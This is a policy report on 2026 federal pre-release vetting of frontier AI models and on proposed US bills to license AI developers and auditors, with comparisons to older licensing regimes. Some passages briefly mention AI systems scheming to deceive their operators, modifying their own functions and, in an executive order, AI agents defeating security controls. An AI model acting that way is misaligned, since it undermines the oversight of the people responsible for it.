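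The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had "shared" their participation with the government. That wording does not make clear who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies. Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as quoted in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). He also wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to teiss.

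CAISI kept testing the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the release date that night and released the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not list them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

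The White House rejected the term "green light". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", and that any meetings or tests are voluntary.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies that reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4 agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish it, so most of the industry does not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

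Some of the framework's contents leaked. On the day of the meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer does not publish it for download. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms the exemption for open models.

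The exemption for open models is hard to justify on grounds of risk. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A review before release would therefore matter more for an open model than for a closed model of the same ability. The exemption makes more sense if its purpose is to protect American open models from delays that Chinese competitors do not face, or if open models remain clearly weaker than the best closed ones.

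Companies continued to show models to the government over the summer. Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic released more models, with new safeguards, on September 1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The White House framework for testing models was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could tell whether a release had gone through review only if the company or an official told them. Sources told Axios on September 9 that they still did not know how to engage the government or who reviews the models, and one summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

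### What a statutory license would add

A license granted under a statute normally comes with protections for the applicant. The 2026 practice lacks most of them.

| Protection | Under a typical licensing statute | Federal practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | In the law or regulations | Classified test and unpublished framework |
| Deadline | In some laws | Up to 30 days of government access, but no limit on a partners-only stage |
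| Reasons | The authority gives grounds for refusing | No details in the June 12 letter, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | To a court or review board | No enforceable rights under the June 2 order |
| Equal treatment | The same rules for all applicants | Letters and requests to single companies |

Real licensing laws also fall short of the middle column. The European regulation on explosives precursors sets no deadline for deciding an application, and British shotgun owners may wait longer in some counties than in others. Regulators also have a good reason to keep part of the AI test secret, because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not justify secrecy about deadlines, appeals or the names of the officials who decide.

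Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick about many of the missing items on June 18. They asked what criteria and timeline he would use to lift the controls, and who would decide. They asked whether Anthropic had first received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before controlling an emerging technology. Holders of ordinary licenses can usually look up the answers to most such questions.

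Anthropic had one formal route, an export license, which it could apply for through the bureau's online portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But a license to serve foreign users is useful to a mass-market company only if it covers nearly all of them, and there was no published standard for qualifying.

### Is it licensing?

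Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the administration's steps amount to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to every other developer.

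Conner gives hypothetical examples of abuse. A president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family has invested release its own. Officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. Nobody has shown that any of this happened. The problem is that secrecy would prevent competitors and voters from finding out if it did.

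He also suspects retaliation. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February and is trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Officials restricted OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, two weeks after restricting Anthropic, which suggests they weren't simply punishing Anthropic. Still, Anthropic got an order rather than the request that OpenAI got. Timing could be an innocent explanation, since officials could ask OpenAI to delay a launch but Fable 5 was already public. They could also have asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily, and the members of Congress asked Lutnick whether they did.

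Administration officials deny that approval is needed, and Kessler defends the controls as a response to a real risk. He expects the government to make more rules for frontier releases, although he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has some outside support on the risk. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence. Conner allows that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The main dispute is therefore about procedure, since few of those involved argue that the government should have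 no power to stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic faced an actual license requirement for 18 days, but it applied only to exports, and its effect on Americans was a by-product. No law or order forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, so under Biber and Ruhl's definition there was nothing to permit. OpenAI's case counts as licensing, if at all, only because the company believed it could not safely refuse.

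### Telling cooperation from compulsion

The request changed OpenAI's plans. Altman wrote that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". But the request compelled OpenAI only if the company expected to be punished for refusing. A company may also agree to an unwelcome request because it finds the security concern reasonable or wants the government as a customer.

The date when officials asked OpenAI for a limited launch would help to show whether it agreed out of fear of being treated like Anthropic. If OpenAI agreed before June 12, that fear cannot explain its decision, but it might if officials asked only afterward. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Letters and meeting notes could also show whether anyone mentioned export controls or whether the Commerce Department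 had a letter to OpenAI ready. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had sent or intended to send such letters to other developers.

The best evidence that federal review is voluntary would be a company that refused review of a covered model, released it and suffered no reprisal. SpaceXAI announced the public release of Grok 4.5 in the same week as GPT-5.6, but this is informative only if officials considered Grok as dangerous as Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the test officials use is classified.

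Kessler has made it harder to tell whether later cooperation is voluntary. Asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, he replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that skips the voluntary process, and that companies now know it, according to S&P Global. Companies that fear these restrictions will now behave the same way as those that would have cooperated anyway. A court ruling that remote access is not an export would remove much of the threat. If developers kept submitting their models for testing after such a ruling, and kept delaying launches when officials asked, it would be much easier to believe that they were cooperating voluntarily.

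## Bills and proposals to license frontier AI developers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic because no statute directly covers the release of an AI model. Several bills in Congress would fill that gap, but most would not license developers. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would license the auditors who examine the largest AI companies, while the companies would only have to register and cooperate.

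### Early proposals, 2023 and 2024

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the hearing, published a similar framework. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The framework was a short outline and set no numerical threshold or standard for passing the tests.

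In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) argued that regulation is needed because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to make safeguards hold after release, and models spread quickly once someone copies or steals them. They recommended safety standards, some means of enforcing them, and registration and reporting so that officials know what companies are building. Licensing was one option for enforcement, though they acknowledged that industry might capture the regulator. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

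Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties wrote the idea into a detailed bill in December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Before release, a developer would run a test designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish in 90 days. It could prohibit release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

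The office had to explain any prohibition, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

Despite that penalty, Romney's bill described a notification system. Under the bill, a model was lawful until the office prohibited it, and a developer did not have to wait for the review to end, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The bill also required owners of the largest data centers to report them, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a data center could in theory complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

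### Four current proposals

Hawley tried again with S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Blumenthal cosponsored. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a revised version of its rules for frontier developers as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

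| | S. 2938 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Release of a model, but only in the sense that the developer must join a testing program | Work as an auditor of large developers | Work as an auditor of the largest developers | Public release of advanced AI; superintelligence is banned |
| Who decides | Secretary of Energy runs the program | Director of CAISI, the federal AI testing center | New Under Secretary of Commerce | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
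| Test | Taking part | Auditor's fitness to judge catastrophic risk | Auditor's independence and methods | Rules the department would write |
| Access | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Unredacted materials, for auditors | Unredacted records, staff and systems, for auditors | Monitoring at every stage |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |
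| Appeal | No procedure in the bill | Fines only through a court | Hearing on emergency orders, then federal court | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Status, December 2026 | In a Senate committee | Never more than a draft in this form | Introduced in the House; not law | Introduced; not law |

Like the bills on laboratories, all three will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

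### S. 2938: a test that nobody can fail

S. 2938 would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. A system counts as advanced if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, although the department could change the definition by a rule that Congress approves. Testers would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by adversaries, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

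The bill does not require a system to do well in the review, so a developer that gave the department everything it asked for could receive an alarming report and still release the model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* calls the program a mandatory federal review system, which is a more accurate term than "license."

Officials could still use the program to delay a release. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for the tests, so the department might decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished. A long queue for testing would then hold up a release as effectively as a refusal, and the bill gives the developer no way to appeal.

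The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit and no adjustment for a company's size. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a small business that adapts a large open model could owe the same daily minimum as the company that trained it. The department could also end up holding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every leading American system, which would make it a tempting target for thieves. The bill sets no rules for guarding the weights.

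Hawley's bill would defer the decision on licensing. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, covering certification, licensing and any new agency. The Secretary would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligence, including nationalization. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

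### Licensing the auditor

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would instead have CAISI's director license "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have to hire one of these organizations to audit their safety measures twice a year. These rules would expire after three years, as would a ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

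*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The act drops both three-year limits. It sorts companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing into three groups, and reserves licensed auditors for the biggest companies.

| Group | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
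|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

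Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file that names its owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because officials have no ground for rejecting a complete statement. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which would add roughly one percent to the AI spending of a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $913,000 a day.

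The auditor, by contrast, needs a specific license. An applicant submits a plan that covers its staff's qualifications and how it will run tests, prescribe corrections and keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

The grounds for revocation are unusually strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's license if the auditor loses its independence, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to carry unacceptable risk. In the last case, the auditor can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Because an auditor with outdated tests is of little use, it can lose its license when technology advances, unlike a licensed gun owner or laboratory.

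A developer passes the audit if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. For example, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The bill does not require that the benefits go to the people who bear the risk.

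If an audit report recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about them, and the auditor has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the auditor's opinion. It must also publish the report with sensitive details removed. The bill penalizes a company for refusing access or hiding findings, but its list of violations does not include rejecting the auditor's advice. Regulations might require corrections in some circumstances. Otherwise, a very large developer could publish a finding that its safeguards were inadequate and continue operating without correcting them.

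### Who pays the auditor, and who can sue

A company that chooses and pays its own examiner has some influence over the result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tests how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

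The FRONTIER Act contains conflict-of-interest rules and lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check an auditor's findings, but the developer picks the auditor. Only a handful of companies are big enough to need a licensed auditor, so losing one client could ruin an auditor's business. Assigning auditors at random would cost little and remove much of the pressure to please developers. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors are independent.

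The threat of revocation, by contrast, gives auditors a reason to list every conceivable weakness, because having warned of a problem helps them keep their licenses. Long lists of minor defects would make the serious ones harder to notice.

Licensed auditors would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a careless assessment contributed to $5 billion in property damage, the auditor would owe nothing. Shavell's analysis favors combining regulation with liability, but this bill would remove most of the liability from the people whose judgment the regulation depends on. A cap on damages would keep auditors partly liable and still answer the argument for immunity, which is that few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them.

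### Emergency orders

The government's main power under the FRONTIER Act is in a separate section on emergencies, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Act would not require developers to obtain a license, but an emergency order would work like the suspension of one.

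1. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days, or less if a hearing ends sooner.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
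4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

These steps provide most of the protections that the export controls on Anthropic lacked, including written reasons and a deadline. But except for constitutional claims, courts could not hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so an order that lasted only 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic did, might end before a court could review it.

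The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some improvised controls, but an official could avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as military espionage. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a separate bill that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

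### A ban with permission below it

Sanders and Casar's proposal combines a ban with a license, much as European law does for explosives precursors. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Companies building less capable but still advanced systems would have to submit plans to a new department before development and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It is the only one of the four proposals that would let an official approve or refuse a release in advance.

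The ban covers superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best models of 2026 already match skilled people at much programming and mathematics, so an official could plausibly argue that the first definition covers products now on sale.

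The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Any good language model can write a convincing lie, so a literal reading of the deception trait would leave very few systems to license. The department would need to decide what level of this ability to ban.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, advanced development would stop until the department had written its rules. Bureaucratic delay usually lets an industry carry on as before, as sellers did while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on verifying licenses stalled. Here, a delay would instead keep the most advanced laboratories closed, so the companies would want the rules finished quickly. An administration that wanted a permanent pause could get one by never writing the rules.

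Senator Sanders argues that the pause holds companies to their own promises. His announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach.

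### What states and the European Union already require

Existing laws require developers to disclose, test and report, but none makes them wait for approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and requires companies to file ownership details. Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline and adds outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce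 serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents. The Commission can fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors too. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a state registry (also described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by January 1, 2029, and that unregistered people may not carry out covered audits from then on. If the state can refuse to register auditors who fail its standards of independence, registration will function as a license.

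Newsom then issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites attempts to use AI to create bioweapons and cases of AI agents defeating security controls. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher law two years earlier, told agencies to write safety regulations. His office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

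The FRONTIER Act might undo some of this. It would stop states from imposing new safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and it specifically covers any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model. A state could no longer license developers on grounds of catastrophic risk, although the bill creates no federal license in its place.

### The comparison with drug approval

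Supporters of AI licensing often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has run trials and the FDA has accepted the results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the agency, and Carson Ezell call this "approval regulation", meaning that the state requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases the license at least partly on the results.

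Carpenter and Ezell find that the method fits frontier AI poorly. Officials would struggle to define the product. Nobody knows the possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them. The harms may spread from one system or user to others. And many different parties build, adapt and use a model. The product is hard to define because a model can change after approval. A tablet reaches patients in the form tested in trials, but a company can give an approved model new tools, a longer memory or further training, and customers can connect it to other software.

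They accept that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more practical later. S. 2938 roughly follows that order, since it would collect several years of test results before Congress settled on a license.

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more skeptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argue that each can fail to prevent the harm it targets. Licensing needs an agency with the right expertise, a scope that does not keep growing and an agreed measure of safety, and they doubt that the government has any of these. Auditing has the same problem, because auditors also need a standard to audit against.

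In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that a company should have to justify its system before using it, because rules that apply only after harm have failed people who had little chance of compensation. The company would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, appropriate, open to correction and free of unlawful discrimination. Placing the burden of proof on the applicant partly answers the complaint that regulators lack expertise, since the agency need not discover every danger itself and can refuse an application that leaves a serious question open.

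But even when the applicant bears the burden of proof, the agency still has to recognize a weak answer. The applicant also bore that burden in 2015, when an official accepted a fake company's assurances and gave it a radioactive-materials license. Malgieri and Pasquale also focus mainly on uses such as hiring or credit, where an agency can compare a system's decisions with what happened to real people. An agency cannot make that comparison for a catastrophe that has not occurred.

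To secure expertise, Romney's bill authorized $50 million, let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on pay and appointment, and required staff who knew AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Such people can earn far more at the companies they would regulate, so the office would probably have depended on outsiders who stayed only briefly.

### Entrenched companies and a captured regulator

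When Altman asked for licenses in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. The suspicion was reasonable, whatever his motives, because a license costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That would add 3 percent to the AI spending of the smallest company that counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, which averages $333 million a year, and 20 percent to the spending of a start-up that put $50 million into a single training run.

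Size limits of this kind resolve much of the objection, and S. 2938 is flawed because it lacks them. Its only threshold is the amount of computing, which gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that now covers a few very large companies will gradually cover smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which protects small companies but misses any that learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

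Delay helps established companies even when fees are trivial, because a company already selling a successful model keeps earning while a challenger waits for approval. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would have this effect on a large scale, since the companies leading at the start would keep their lead until it ended. A deadline like Romney's 90 days limits the advantage, provided that an application is automatically approved if the agency doesn't respond in time.

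Regulatory capture is harder to prevent through the wording of a bill, because the regulator would deal with perhaps half a dozen companies, all much richer than it is. Licensing auditors moves part of the problem to the auditors. Publishing reports helps because outside researchers can see what the auditor found and how the government responded. The FRONTIER Act requires publication but allows companies to remove trade secrets and security details, and the Under Secretary would settle disputes about what they remove.

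Industry is divided over California's auditor laws. According to Xinhua, OpenAI supported them and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian system could fragment the rules. That objection supports having one federal system but has little bearing on whether the system should include licenses.

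### Open models

S. 2938 counts the release of an open model as deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing program before releasing it. Under a true licensing law, revoking permission for an open model would be useless because nobody can recall the copies. A cautious official would therefore refuse many open models that they would have approved as closed ones.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover modified copies of a restricted model and, in many cases, later models trained on its outputs. The orders bind the developer and people who knowingly work with it. If thousands of strangers had already downloaded the weights, enforcing the orders against them would be impractical.

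In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object to the whole strategy of licensing. They group licenses to build or distribute powerful AI with other attempts to stop it from spreading, which they consider hard to enforce. They also argue that a single failure or abuse can do more damage if a few approved companies supply everyone. They would work on resilience instead, for example by helping organizations find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them.

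The argument is strong for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws. It is weaker for biology, because even if a model that helps someone design a pathogen may also help design a vaccine, manufacturing and distributing the vaccine takes months. Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to object to a license limited to dangers that defenders cannot quickly counter, and such a license would not apply to most open models.

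### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. In 1999, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to rule that the government could not require a license to publish encryption source code abroad. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

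Whether model weights are speech remains unsettled. People can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights for their meaning. A model's answers look more like speech, and customers have an interest in receiving them. A court would probably consider the license's purpose. The office Romney proposed could consider only weapons and cyber risks, so the government could argue that it was regulating what a model does, not the opinions it expresses. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposed test of accuracy or appropriateness would require officials to judge content, which would make it much easier to challenge in the United States.

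The delay before court review is a weak point in the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. An exception for constitutional claims would let a developer challenge the section itself immediately, but the developer would have to wait to argue that the Secretary had misjudged its model.

### Rivalry with China

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China. If the winner takes everything, even a short delay is dangerous. Altman had adopted a similar view by May 2025, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

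How much a license slows a company depends on what it covers. A review before public release delays sales and customer feedback, but the company can keep training its next model. A license to develop, or a pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, stops the research itself. If the American lead were six months, a 90-day review of releases would cut the lead in released products by half and the lead in research by much less. A two-year pause would eliminate both unless China paused as well.

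Sanders accepts that the most dangerous systems require an agreement with China, which he compares to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. Roll Call reports that Casar has met resistance, including from people in the tech industry, to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Their bill directs the government to seek an agreement but does not make the pause conditional on one.

License conditions could also protect the American lead in AI. A rival that steals a model's weights saves the whole cost of training. A developer racing its competitors may spend too little on security, because the country bears much of the loss from a theft. If every leading company has to meet the same condition, spending more on security no longer puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Romney's bill would have imposed cybersecurity standards on developers and made chip sellers and cloud providers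 check the identity of foreign customers.

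## How far screening, inspection and revocation carry over to AI developers

The bills on AI borrow methods from older licensing regimes, which have run long enough for their weak points to show.

| | Guns (England and Wales; Illinois) | Radioactive sources (United States) | Select agents (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the license covers | One person's possession of guns | An organization's possession and use, up to a set quantity | A laboratory's possession, use and transfer of listed agents |
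| Whom officials screen | The owner | The organization, which screens its own staff for categories 1 and 2 | The laboratory and everyone with access |
| What inspectors can count | Guns, if they know which ones the holder has | Capsules and their activity | Vials, though a theft may leave the count unchanged |
| How officials withdraw permission | Revoke the license, then recover the guns | Suspend or revoke the license | Stop some or all work; agents may stay locked up on site |
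| Main known failure | Police returned a gun in Plymouth and never collected one in Aurora | Sellers accepted forged licenses | Today's checks would not have excluded the main suspect in the anthrax letters |

A gun, a radioactive capsule and a vial of a pathogen are physical objects that someone can find and lock away. A frontier model is a file of numbers, which its developer can copy quickly and make more capable after a regulator has examined it. Of the three, pathogens are the most similar to models, because a thief can grow a stock from a tiny sample.

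### Setting a threshold for AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets exact thresholds for its stricter duties using a source's activity, measured in becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Two competent laboratories will get nearly the same figure for the same capsule, and the activity then falls at a known rate. An AI model has no equivalent quantity. Even with a precise unit, the commissioners who split over category 3 sources disagreed about how much danger a given level of activity implied, though not about how to measure it.

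Most of the American bills count the operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates these as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, and an inspector could check them against chip records and cloud bills.

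But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with an eighth of that, well below the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. She estimates that if better methods have doubled the speed of progress, efficiency must be improving perhaps two and a half to three times as fast as before. A threshold fixed in a statute would then go out of date sooner.

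In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the actual token at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among three equally likely tokens.

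OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematical problems (perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1). The proposed limits would be voluntary, but a licensing law could use the same measure.

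Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves when methods get better as well as when companies spend more. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than compute alone for this reason.

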